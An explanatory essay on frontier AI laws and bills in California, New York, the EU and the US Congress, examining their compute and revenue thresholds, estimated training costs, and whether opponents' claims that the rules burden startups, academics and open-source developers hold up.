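# Startups, academics and open-source developers as the stated victims of frontier AI rules

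## Who frontier AI rules cover and who is exempt

Frontier AI rules are laws and bills that place safety, disclosure or audit duties on developers of the most powerful general-purpose AI models, in practice those that take the most computing to train. The European Union, California and New York have enacted such rules, and members of the US Congress have proposed more. The main rules apply their duties, or their heavier duties, only to developers that exceed a set amount of computing, money or both.

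Opponents have nonetheless often said the rules would burden people who seem to fall well below the threshold for coverage. In June 2025 New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act. It applied only to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* (2025). The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies and universities that IBM and Meta launched in 2023, campaigned against the bill and warned of "a chilling effect on the US open-source ecosystem" that would reach startups and researchers.

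The threshold doesn't refute the warning by itself, because a startup that will never spend $100 million on computing may still build its product on a model from a company that has. But the warning could also suit that company. Either the rules really put small developers (startups, academic groups and open-source hobbyists) at risk, or small developers served as cover for the largest ones. The largest developers are the few companies, such as OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, that train frontier models and have very large revenues. Some critics also hold that the rules themselves favour those companies, regardless of who complained about them.

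In December 2026, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a technology trade group, argued that inconsistent state requirements could be especially costly for smaller businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). He was talking about state technology rules in general, including age-verification laws.

### Compute, weights and thresholds

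An AI model of the kind at issue is a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. To train the model, a computer runs data through it, measures how far the output is from the desired one, adjusts every weight slightly, and repeats this an enormous number of times. These steps consist of additions and multiplications, each of which is called a floating-point operation, or FLOP. The total number of FLOPs used in training is the model's training compute.

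For language models, engineers commonly estimate that total as

training compute ≈ 6 × (number of weights) × (number of tokens),

where a token is a word or a piece of a word in the training text. A model with 400 billion weights that trains on 42 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × (4 × 10^11) × (4.2 × 10^13), or roughly 10^26 FLOP. That number, a one with 26 zeros after it, appears in nearly every American bill on the subject.

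Most people who work with a large model don't train it from scratch. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on additional data, usually with far less compute than the original training took. A company that wants a model to summarise medical notes can take a general model and train it further on medical notes. California's SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed, defined fine-tuning similarly, as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data", according to the copy of the text in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). Under the bill, a "covered model" was one large enough to be regulated, and a "covered model derivative" was a copy of it, either unmodified or changed in one of several ways after the initial training.

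Developers can also make a cheaper model through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one so that it gains similar abilities. The RAISE Act as first passed, the New York State Senate's *S. 6953--B*, defined distillation as any supervised learning technique that uses a larger model or its output to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

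What outsiders can do with a model depends on their access to its weights. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with suitable hardware can run, study and modify the model without asking. People in this debate often call such models "open source", although the developer may keep the training data and code private. With a closed model, outsiders send requests to the developer's servers and can modify the model only as far as the developer allows. Anyone who builds on, modifies or deploys a model that another company trained is a downstream developer, as are most startups that sell AI products.

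Legislators who want to regulate a handful of companies without naming them need a test that those companies can apply to themselves, ideally before training begins. Several of SB 1047's duties began before the first training run, when nobody could yet have examined the model's abilities, but a developer planning a run that large already has a good idea of how much compute it will use. A compute threshold uses that amount as the legal trigger. A cost threshold uses the price of the compute instead, which SB 1047 based on average cloud rates at the start of training, as the developer reasonably assessed them. A revenue threshold measures the company that owns the model rather than the model itself. All three are proxies for danger or for the ability to bear a regulatory burden, and they go out of date at different speeds.

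The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill from July, is unusually explicit about the purpose of its thresholds. A Commerce Department official would set them to include developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leave out those whose activities do not. The official could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

### What a 10^26 FLOP training run costs

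Suppose a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. This is an assumption, but a reasonable one for Nvidia's H100, a chip of the 2022 generation on which companies have trained many large models. Its peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic is close to 10^15 operations per second, and a well-run training job gets around 40 percent of that. The run then takes

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds,

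which is about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill comes to roughly $140 million. Rental prices move around a good deal, and each 50 cents on the hourly rate shifts the total by about $35 million.

A university group with eight such chips, which fit in one ordinary server, would need about 990 years of continuous running to reach the threshold, because it could perform about 10^23 operations a year.

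Newer hardware shortens the run, but not enough to put it within such a group's reach. Nvidia's B200 has a little over twice the H100's peak speed in the same arithmetic. At 40 percent of that peak and an assumed $4 per chip-hour, the same run takes about 31 million chip-hours and costs about $123 million. The eight-chip group would still need 440 years to finish it. Training in 8-bit arithmetic can cut the time and cost further, by up to half.

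The H100 figures can also be used to estimate the cost of reaching other compute thresholds. SB 1047 treated a fine-tuned model as a new covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. At $2 an hour, that much compute costs about $42 million, so in this example the compute test is harder to meet. The EU's threshold is 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the American threshold of 10^26, and reaching it costs about $14 million. These estimates exclude salaries, data and failed experiments, and they cover making a model rather than building something on one.

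### The laws and bills

The table gives the size tests in the most relevant texts. "None" in the last column means that the definitions don't exempt any named kind of small developer, so whether a developer is covered depends only on the thresholds.

| Law or bill | Status in early December 2026 | Compute threshold | Cost or spending threshold | Revenue threshold | Exemptions by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
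| California SB 1047, as passed in 2024 | Dead: Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or fine-tuning of a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 | Over $100 million for training; over $10 million for fine-tuning | None | None |
| EU AI Act (2024) | In force; duties for general-purpose models apply since August 2025 | Over 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk" | None | None | Models built and put into service solely for scientific research; a partial exemption for open-source models ends at systemic risk |
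| California SB 53 (2025) | In force since 1 January 2026 | Over 10^26 operations | None | Over $500 million a year, for heavier duties | None |
| New York RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | Governor Hochul signed it in December 2025; amendments of 2026 replaced its size tests | Over 10^26 operations | Over $100 million for the model, and over $100 million in total for the developer | None | Accredited colleges and universities, for academic research |
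| New York RAISE Act, as amended in 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Over 10^26 operations | None | Over $500 million a year, for heavier duties | Accredited colleges and universities, for academic research; Empire AI, a research computing consortium |
| Federal FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), as introduced in July 2026 | In House committees; a co-author is rewriting it | Over 10^26 operations | At least $1 billion of AI development spending in 36 months ("large"); at least $10 billion ("very large") | Over $50 million in the same 36 months ("large"); over $5 billion ("very large") | None |

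Under SB 1047, a newly trained model had to pass both the compute test and the cost test to be covered, so a run above 10^26 operations that cost $90 million would have fallen outside the bill. SB 53 has no cost test. Anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations is a "frontier developer" with some duties, and one with revenue above $500 million is a "large frontier developer" with more, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). The committee also reports that the revenue threshold was raised from $100 million to $500 million to meet opponents' concerns.

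New York then adopted the same structure. Hochul had objected that the original bill "would impose broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", and the amendments she later signed aligned it with California's law, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York's law still differs from California's in explicitly exempting academic institutions, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's SB 1047 and SB 53 instead both included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers.

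Two counting rules affect which developers meet the thresholds. The California, New York and federal texts count a company's revenue together with that of its affiliates, so a small laboratory inside a very large group doesn't count as small. Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the amending bill, a model's computing total includes the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material modification that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The FRONTIER Act has nearly the same wording.

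The FRONTIER Act puts a laboratory in its upper tiers only if it has both high revenue and high spending. A laboratory that had spent $3 billion on research but sold almost nothing would stay in the bottom tier.

The Illinois legislature passed a frontier model safety bill before the first federal draft appeared in June 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists that bill, SB 315, with SB 53 and the RAISE Act as one of the closely related state statutes that the FRONTIER Act would override.

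That is now in doubt. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on 23 July 2026 with a clause barring states from imposing new duties on AI developers in the areas it covers. On 19 November, after Democrats had won the House, Trahan released an outline under which more protective state laws would survive. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported ten days later that no full text had followed. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes. The federal thresholds in the table therefore come from the July text and may change.

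A rival House bill, the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) from Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, would set different criteria for coverage. It would require covered companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down. A system would be covered only if training it cost over $100 million in computing and its operator had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

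### What a covered developer has to do

The main duty is to write and follow a safety plan. The plan must explain how the developer tests its models for catastrophic risk (in SB 53, a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion of damage) and what it does about the risks it finds. Developers must also report serious safety incidents to the government, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Some of the bills add outside audits. SB 1047 would have required a yearly audit for every covered developer, SB 53 requires none, and the FRONTIER Act would require one for "large" developers and continuing assessment by a licensed verifier for "very large" ones.

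Developers below a revenue threshold can still have obligations. Under SB 53, a developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations but has less than $500 million in revenue doesn't have to publish a safety plan. It must still report serious incidents and publish a short report with each new frontier model. That report gives the developer's website and a way to contact it, along with the model's release date, supported languages and types of output, intended uses, and any general restrictions on those uses.

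## The case that the rules reach startups, academics and open-source developers

Some people who warned that frontier AI rules would hurt small developers agreed that the rules didn't cover them. On 6 August 2024 Engine (2024), a nonprofit that lobbies for startups, wrote to Senator Scott Wiener to oppose his bill, SB 1047. Engine accepted his point that the bill, if already in force, would apply to only a handful of companies. The same day, in *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (2024) made a similar concession about academic models but still predicted that the bill would damage universities, the public sector and "little tech". Both thought the harm would come from how other companies reacted to the bill, or later, once smaller groups had grown enough to meet its thresholds.

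### The Little Tech agenda

A month before Li's article, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published *The Little Tech Agenda*, a manifesto about technology startups, which it calls "Little Tech" in contrast to the established companies of Big Tech. Its founders, Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), argue that a successful company starts small, comes to dominate its market, and then seeks laws that new competitors can't afford to obey, so as to "pull the rope ladder up behind them". This is regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules to serve themselves. They promise to support politicians of either party who back startups and to oppose those who don't. They write little about AI itself.

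Matt Perault, who became the firm's head of AI policy that November, argues in *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development* (2025) that the law should punish people who use AI to commit fraud or violate civil rights, and should leave the training of models alone. If someone injures another person with a hammer, he writes, the law punishes the attacker and doesn't regulate how people make hammers. He thinks rules on training burden startups with costs that large companies can easily absorb, and do nothing to catch people who commit fraud.

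Andrew Ng, who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI and runs a fund that invests in AI, used the example of an electric motor to make the same argument about SB 1047. Writing in TIME after the State Assembly passed the bill, he pointed out that the same motor can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and that its maker can't control which. He would regulate products such as the blender rather than the motor. The heads of Microsoft and Andreessen Horowitz endorsed the same general approach in a joint statement, *AI for Startups* (Horowitz, Smith and colleagues, 2024). They asked governments to focus on the misuse of AI and to consider the burden on startups before adopting a rule.

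One objection is that punishment comes too late for a catastrophe. Frontier AI rules are meant to prevent events such as an attack that kills more than 50 people, which no fine or prison sentence can undo. In *The Little Tech Agenda for AI*, a 2025 podcast from Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), Perault answers that the legal system normally waits until someone has broken the law, and that attempts to predict violations are invasive and often don't work. He doesn't treat this principle as absolute, though, and says existing law is a good place to start but "probably not where we end".

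That dispute would remain even if the rules never cost a small developer a dollar. To show that small developers would pay, opponents needed to explain how the costs could reach them, and their arguments describe five routes:

- A loosely drafted rule could cover a small developer directly.
- A developer could be liable for what other people do with modified copies of its model.
- Large companies could stop publishing model weights that small developers depend on.
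- A fixed threshold could catch more firms as compute gets cheaper and startups raise more money.
- A small developer could have to buy expensive legal advice just to learn what the rule requires of it.

### Loose drafting

In June 2024 the startup accelerator Y Combinator and about 140 AI startups signed a letter against SB 1047, according to Silicon Republic's *Y Combinator rallies start-ups against California's AI safety bill* (2024). The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) counts more than 130 founders among the signatories and reports that they complained about "vague language". They objected most sharply to a clause requiring developers to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, writing that it meant developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software".

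In Bloomberg Law's *AI Startups Push to Limit or Kill California Public Safety Bill* (2024), Chris Lengerich, founder of the startup Context Fund, said that perjury makes sense for statements about the past, but the bill would require developers to swear to a model's risks before training it. He said an unknown judge and jury might interpret those risks differently ten years later, with no earlier cases to guide anyone.

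Ng read the bill closely and found it "ambiguous and very hard to follow". In *California’s Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, a letter to readers of his newsletter, he asked how a team could swear to the harms its model might cause when leading researchers disagree about them. He also objected to the Frontier Model Division, a new state body whose board could change how much fine-tuning compute triggered the bill's duties, so that a small team that had been exempt could then have to hire an auditor.

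Even a company that stayed below the threshold might have to prove it. The R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047* pointed out that the cost of a training run isn't always easy to state. It predicted that the new division would inspect companies' finances to check that they weren't training covered models, which would burden exempt companies too.

Among small developers, the rules mainly apply directly to startups that train or heavily fine-tune their own models, but they could also apply to researchers who pool their resources. Yacine Jernite, a researcher at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, told Goldman (2024), in *California AI bill SB-1047 sparks fierce debate*, that public bodies, charities and coalitions of researchers also train models that the bill might affect. Li predicted that academic models would eventually cross the threshold if governments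 gave universities much more computing power.

A run of 10^26 operations that finishes in three months needs about 32,000 chips working at once, if each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second. The rules would directly cover an individual professor only as part of a very large public project, and at present prices they wouldn't directly cover a hobbyist at all.

Legislators also fixed some of the drafting. By late August, Ng had acknowledged in TIME that amendments had removed the criminal perjury clause and added thresholds of $10 million and $100 million. He called the amended bill "less bad" but still opposed it. Y Combinator's objection about prison was therefore fair when the founders signed their letter in June, but it was out of date by the time the bill reached the governor. Andreessen Horowitz argued in a letter of 2 August that the bill still applied to startups.

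A year later, on its campaign page against New York's RAISE Act, the AI Alliance claimed that the law binds any developer that spends more than $5 million on compute for a model distilled from a frontier model. This was wrong from the start, because the Act's $100 million test of total spending also applied to those developers. A startup that spent $6 million on one distilled model and trained nothing else would have been exempt.

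### Liability for modified models

Opponents of SB 1047 feared that a company that published a model would be held responsible for its misuse, even if a stranger fine-tuned the model to remove its safeguards and a criminal used the modified copy to attack a power grid. Anjney Midha, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that the bill made developers liable for the "downstream use or modification" of their models (Midha, 2024, *What You Need to Know About SB 1047*). Ng had warned in an earlier letter, *Blenders Versus Bombs*, that the builder of a large model might be liable if someone used it to cause $500 million in damage, and that no builder could guarantee this wouldn't happen. Y Combinator and its founders wanted responsibility to rest with "those who abuse these tools".

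Li extended the argument to "budding coders and entrepreneurs", who can't predict every use of their models either. But that wouldn't make them liable under the bill. In his published reply to Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which Goldman quotes, Wiener wrote that the attorney general could sue only the developer of a covered model, and only if the developer had skipped its safety evaluation or failed to take steps against catastrophic risk, and a catastrophe had followed. These rules would apply to a coder only if they had spent over $100 million on training a model, or over $10 million on fine-tuning a covered one.

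The liability applied mainly to the largest developers and perhaps a few very well-funded startups. It would affect a professor or hobbyist only if those companies responded by restricting access to their models.

### Fewer open-weight releases

The main thing that different kinds of small developer have in common is their use of open-weight models. Startups build products on them because they can't afford to train comparable models, academics need the weights to study how a model works, and hobbyists can run and modify them at home. A rule that leads a large company to keep its weights private can hurt all of these people, even if it doesn't cover them.

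House Science Committee Democrats argued in an August 2024 letter to Wiener that smaller companies have access to advanced models only because bigger companies have released them. They wrote that if the law held the original developer responsible for misuse, the "natural response" would be to stop the releases. According to Bloomberg Law, opponents particularly feared that Meta would stop releasing its models, because so many startups used them.

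Developers also can't see what people do with a model's weights after downloading them. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, says in Stanford Law School's *Is a “Rogue AI” Catastrophe Coming?* that it is "essentially impossible" for companies that release their code to track the changes and ensure that an off switch works. The AI Alliance raised a similar objection to the RAISE Act's duty to report safety incidents, which included unauthorised use of a model's weights, within 72 hours. It predicted that New York's developers would be left with a few proprietary models to choose from.

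Li focused on SB 1047's requirement that developers be able to shut a model down completely. She thought programmers would hesitate to build on a model that someone else might delete, and asked how universities could train computer science students without access to suitable models. But Bloomberg Law had reported at the time that Wiener promised in June to exempt open-source models from the shutdown requirement and to clarify that their developers wouldn't be liable once others had substantially fine-tuned them. Li mentioned neither promise in her article, published two months later.

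Not all academics shared her view. The signatories of the *Open Letter Supporting SB1047 from Academics* wrote that many of them worked with open-weight models every day and that such models made some research easier. They accepted that researchers could lose access to some models, but still supported the bill because they thought releasing some future models might do more harm than good.

Both sides were guessing how companies would behave. Meta's managers might have withheld a model because of SB 1047, or they might have published it after extra tests. They might also have stopped publishing for commercial reasons unrelated to the bill.

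### Thresholds that catch more firms over time

Engine told Wiener that his thresholds reflected what was possible in 2024 and would soon look arbitrary. As compute gets cheaper, a startup may afford a training run that once only OpenAI or Google could pay for. In a16z's *What Counts as an AI Startup?*, Guido Appenzeller, an investor at Andreessen Horowitz, says any number that legislators write into a law is "a time bomb" because a hobbyist's computer will eventually reach it.

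He doesn't think startups need to wait for that. A few PhD students with a good idea sometimes raise more than $100 million, he says, and spend much of it on compute. A regulator who judges size by the number of computing operations would then see their company as large, even though it has only a few employees. That is why he and Perault prefer thresholds based on revenue.

The R Street coalition objected to a cost threshold for almost the opposite reason. It argued that if one company trains a model just above the threshold, a competitor might be able to train an equally good one for less money six months later and escape regulation. Under SB 1047's cost test, cheaper compute alone would have taken models out of coverage. Appenzeller's complaint fits SB 53 better, since SB 53 has no cost test.

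Andreessen Horowitz's policy staff also reject the reassurance that a bill "just applies to three or five companies". Perault says on the firm's podcast that Andreessen Horowitz wants startups to compete with the largest developers at the frontier, and a startup that succeeds will cross the threshold. In *Matt Perault on the Little Tech Agenda*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare, Frazier, Perault and Patja (2025) discuss how a startup close to a threshold may decide not to grow past it. Well-funded startups would face these problems first, academics would face them only with far more public compute, and hobbyists would face them last.

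### The fixed cost of legal advice

A fixed cost stays about the same however large the company is. Suppose a legal review costs $100,000. A startup that spends $2 million a year would spend 5 percent of its budget on the review, while a company that spends $20 billion would spend 0.0005 percent. A startup that is unsure whether the rules apply to it also has to pay for the review, even if the lawyer concludes that it's exempt.

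In the Lawfare interview with Kevin Frazier and colleagues, Perault recalls that Meta's policy team grew from a dozen or two people when he joined to several hundred. Many of the companies he now works with have no policy staff and no general counsel. He also took part in a human-rights assessment at Facebook, and remembers that the auditor's fee was only part of the expense. Employees had to arrange meetings, find documents and explain the company's procedures, and he guesses that at most companies such an audit takes up a large part of somebody's job. Frazier added that few independent auditors have the expertise to assess an AI company, so a startup may have to wait for one.

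Appenzeller, speaking as an investor on a16z's podcast on startups, describes a typical company of seven people, most with computer science doctorates and none with a legal background. If it has to write an impact report, it can hire someone, pay an outside firm, or stay out of the market that requires the report. Each choice slows it down relative to its competitors. Differing state laws can multiply the work, which is why Engine and Perault both prefer national rules.

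An open-source project may be worse off than a startup because it often has no income. Ng's letter on developers at risk singles out contributors who can't pay for lobbyists, auditors or lawyers. A professor can usually ask the university's lawyers, though they may advise against a project if the law is unclear. A hobbyist who isn't sure whether a project is legal will probably drop it, and others may never hear about the law.

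These accounts are plausible, but nearly all come from people who opposed the rules, and none includes a compliance cost that a startup has paid under a frontier AI rule. Measured effects are available only for other technology laws.

### Evidence from the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since May 2018 to organisations of almost every size that handle the personal data of people in the EU. They must have a legal basis for using the data, document what they do with it, and respond to people who ask to see or delete their records. Economists have studied the GDPR's effects on small firms.

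Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. They found that GDPR drove out about a third of the available apps and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. Using an economic model of the app market, they estimated that the law reduced both app use and the benefit to consumers by about a third in the long run. This estimate leaves out the value of the privacy that people gained. Some of the missing apps may have depended on careless data collection, which the law was supposed to stop.

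Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2023), in *Privacy and Market Concentration*, studied the outside vendors that more than 27,000 popular websites used for services such as advertising and measuring traffic. In the week after the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) took effect, the websites used 15 percent fewer vendors. They were more likely to drop small ones, so concentration in the vendor market rose by 17 percent. Most of the effect had faded by the end of 2018, although it lasted longer in advertising. The small vendors lost business because of their customers' decisions, regardless of how much they spent on lawyers themselves.

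*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) compared companies with more and less exposure to EU markets before and after 2018. Profits fell by about 8 percent at the exposed companies and sales by about 2 percent. Profits fell almost twice as much at small technology companies, while large ones were relatively unaffected, as one would expect from a fixed cost.

### Colorado's law and its replacement

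Colorado's 2024 AI Act covered both developers and "deployers", businesses that use an AI system, and dealt mainly with discrimination. A landlord who screened tenants with purchased software could be a deployer. The law required risk management programmes and impact assessments for high-risk systems, according to AI Central's *Free to Build* (2026). Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could avoid some of the paperwork if they didn't train the system on their own data, but small developers of high-risk systems had no similar exemption.

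In the 2025 a16z podcast, Perault used Colorado's law as his main example of one that startups couldn't manage. He said a company without a lawyer would have to decide whether its product was high-risk and then try to predict whether it would discriminate. He preferred a proposal from that year's special legislative session, which would simply have confirmed that using AI to break the state's anti-discrimination law was illegal.

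Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, SB 189, on 14 May 2026. AI Central reports that the new law focuses on deployers, who must disclose their use of AI and offer human review of important decisions. Only the attorney general can enforce it, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The 2024 law's duties had not yet begun when Polis signed, because legislators had postponed them to the end of June. Colorado therefore shows that politicians came to see the burden as too heavy, but it provides no measurements of that burden.

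### How far the evidence carries over

Supporters of frontier AI rules can reply that neither the GDPR nor Colorado's law was confined to frontier developers. The GDPR applied to companies that held personal data, and Colorado's law applied to companies that built or used software that helped decide who got a job or a loan. Very small companies commonly do these things. SB 53 applies only to companies that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and a startup that has never rented more than a few dozen chips can tell without a lawyer that it hasn't done that. The GDPR figures can't show how many such startups a frontier AI rule would harm, because most of them would have nothing to comply with.

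Colorado's law also undercuts the slogan about regulating use instead of development. In April 2024 the research lab Answer.AI, in *SB-1047 will stifle open-source AI and decrease safety*, urged California to regulate high-risk applications such as healthcare and criminal justice and leave model development alone. Colorado regulated high-risk applications, and its law alarmed startups, because far more of them use AI in hiring or lending than train frontier models. Perault can answer that he wants to punish harmful uses after they occur, without requiring any paperwork beforehand. But then he is objecting to advance paperwork, which a law can require of people who use models as easily as of people who train them.

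The evidence applies much better to a company like the ones Appenzeller describes, with seven employees and enough money to train a model above the compute threshold. It would have duties and nobody on staff to handle them. The same may be true of a startup that fine-tunes a very large open-weight model and doesn't know whether the original training run counts towards its own total. Appenzeller raises this question, and answering it could require a lawyer even if the answer is no. Below SB 53's revenue threshold, though, the lighter duties of incident reports and a short publication should cost much less than complying with the GDPR.

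## Two accounts of how the largest developers benefit

Supporters and opponents of frontier AI rules each accuse the other of helping the largest developers. Supporters argue that the rules exempted small developers, so warnings about startups mainly protected the companies that would have had to comply. Opponents reply that the burden of complying protects those companies, because OpenAI or Google can easily bear it and a new competitor may not be able to.

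### Small developers as cover

Scott Wiener had to deny early on that technology giants had written SB 1047. At a 2024 town hall described in Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*, he said the big companies had "not been cheerleading for this bill, to put it mildly", and pointed out that TechNet, a technology trade association, opposed it. He had also turned down proposals to require a licence for training models above a certain size. Licensing would have helped an established company that wanted to keep competitors out, since a regulator could refuse a licence to a newcomer.

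Wiener announced at the same event that the bill would soon cover a model only if it cost at least $100 million to train. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, thought this change badly weakened the bill, because falling prices would let increasingly powerful models escape it. But he also thought it settled the argument about small developers. His *SB 1047 Is Weakened* called it "Obvious Nonsense" to claim that the bill would still affect academics or small businesses. He also rejected the idea that anyone planning to spend $100 million on one model could be called small.

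That deals with who has to comply, but it doesn't help a startup that loses access to open-weight models because Meta stops publishing them. Zvi himself explained that the amended bill would keep the original developer responsible for a modified copy unless the modification used more than 25 percent of the original training compute. Meta therefore still had a reason to be cautious about releasing its weights.

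In New York, the Tech Oversight Project (2025), an advocacy group that supported the RAISE Act, made a similar case on behalf of Alex Bores. Bores was the Act's lead sponsor in the State Assembly and was running for Congress. The group expected the Act to apply to the models of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft. It also pointed out that Marc Andreessen and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, both backed the political committee that had chosen Bores as its first target. Andreessen was thus on the same side as an executive of a large incumbent, although his firm presents itself as the defender of startups against such companies.

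Dave Karpf, a professor at George Washington University, argues in *The “Little Tech Agenda” is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (2024) that Andreessen Horowitz opposes Big Tech only when it competes with startups the firm has invested in, and is happy for Big Tech to buy those same startups. On this view, the "Little Tech" label mostly serves investors. But Karpf spends more time on cryptocurrency, taxes and consumer protection than on AI bills, and he doesn't examine whether any frontier AI rule would have reached the firm's startups, so his argument about the firm's motives doesn't show that its warnings are wrong.

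The argument about cover can also be right even if no one is lying. A professor may sincerely fear losing access to Meta's models, and saying so may help Meta avoid an audit.

### Rules as a barrier to competitors

The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argued that SB 1047 would benefit the companies it was supposed to restrain. Its *California’s Gift to Big Tech* (2024) predicted "insurmountable barriers to entry" even after the $100 million test was added to the bill. It objected that reporting requirements would burden developers with few resources and that a new state agency could demand compliance from companies of any size. It also argued that open models let small teams compete with the largest companies, giving those companies a motive to want open models regulated.

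The commentary doesn't explain how a developer with few resources would spend $100 million on a single training run. Its argument about open models is more plausible, but Meta, the main American publisher of large open-weight models, was itself one of the largest developers.

In 2026, the conservative newsletter amuse applied a more careful version of the argument to the federal FRONTIER Act. It acknowledged that the bill puts its heaviest duties on the biggest companies, but objected that there might be too few outside experts to assess them. If only three firms qualify and each appointment takes nine months, it argued, the shortage "does the work a ban would have done". It said a company with $5 billion in revenue can wait or keep an assessor on retainer, while a laboratory of 12 engineers with a better model runs out of money.

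These accounts lead to different expectations about what the largest developers will do:

- If small developers were cover, the largest developers should oppose the rules, talk about startups while doing so, and keep opposing the rules after legislators exempt startups.
- If the rules are a barrier, the largest developers should support them, and should prefer low thresholds that catch smaller competitors. They should also favour requirements that depend on something scarce, such as a licensed assessor.

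A company's position on exemptions is better evidence of its motives than its general support for regulation. A company that wants to burden smaller rivals has little reason to ask legislators to exempt them. But supporting such exemptions doesn't rule out wanting to burden large rivals. The competitors that worry Anthropic most are probably OpenAI and Google, and an exemption for small companies wouldn't help either of them.

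### The FRONTIER Act's tiers and the supply of assessors

The text that the U.S. House of Representatives published in July 2026 answers much of the newsletter's objection. The bill has three tiers, and each adds duties to the one below:

- Every developer that trains a model above the compute threshold must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. It doesn't need an outside auditor.
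- A "large" developer must also publish a safety plan, register with the Commerce Department, and hire an independent auditor once a year. The auditor doesn't need a licence.
- A "very large" developer must also retain a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months on whether its safety measures are adequate.

The laboratory of 12 engineers would be in the bottom tier unless, over the previous three years, it had spent at least $1 billion on AI development and taken in more than $50 million. A shortage of licensed assessors couldn't delay it, because it wouldn't need one until it had passed $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending over three years.

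The bill requires very large developers to retain an assessor and respond to the findings, but even they wouldn't have to wait for the assessor's approval before releasing a model. A company that failed to retain an assessor could face a penalty of up to $1 million a day, or about $365 million a year for one continuing violation. That is roughly 11 percent of what a company at the $10 billion spending threshold spends on AI development in an average year. The government could also ask a court to order compliance. If the assessor finds a failure, its report must identify the problem and recommend corrections, which addresses the newsletter's worry that a developer might never learn why it failed.

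The drafters also gave developers time to find an assessor. The duty to retain one begins a year after the Commerce Department licenses the first assessor with room for a client, or 90 days after a developer becomes very large, whichever is later. But this helps companies already in the top tier more than later arrivals. By the time a newcomer reaches that tier, the existing companies might have hired all the good assessors, and the newcomer would have 90 days to find one. This would be a real disadvantage, but only for a company that already had billions of dollars in revenue.

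The middle tier may be a bigger problem. Suppose a startup has spent $1 billion on AI over three years and earned $60 million. It would have to hire an auditor with no financial interest in the startup and experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Such auditors are hard to find, as Kevin Frazier said in his interview with Matt Perault. The bill requires a yearly government study of the assessor market, including its capacity and barriers to entry, but the study covers only licensed assessors, so it could miss a shortage of the unlicensed auditors this startup needs.

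amuse calls the study "useful and late", because it would describe a shortage after one had formed. The newsletter proposes that the government publish waiting times and consider letting developers take evidence from one assessor to another, so that changing assessors doesn't mean repeating a year's work. The bill already lets assessors subcontract specialised work and protects them from most lawsuits, which should make the business easier to enter. On the other hand, they must show that they are independent of the AI industry, where many of the relevant experts work.

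Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed and promotes this model of independent verification, expects "a competitive market" of assessors. Nobody can check that prediction yet, since no assessor holds a federal licence. Demand for assessors could also grow. Lori Trahan's rewrite of the bill would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models, according to the Politico report that Lau and colleagues cite.

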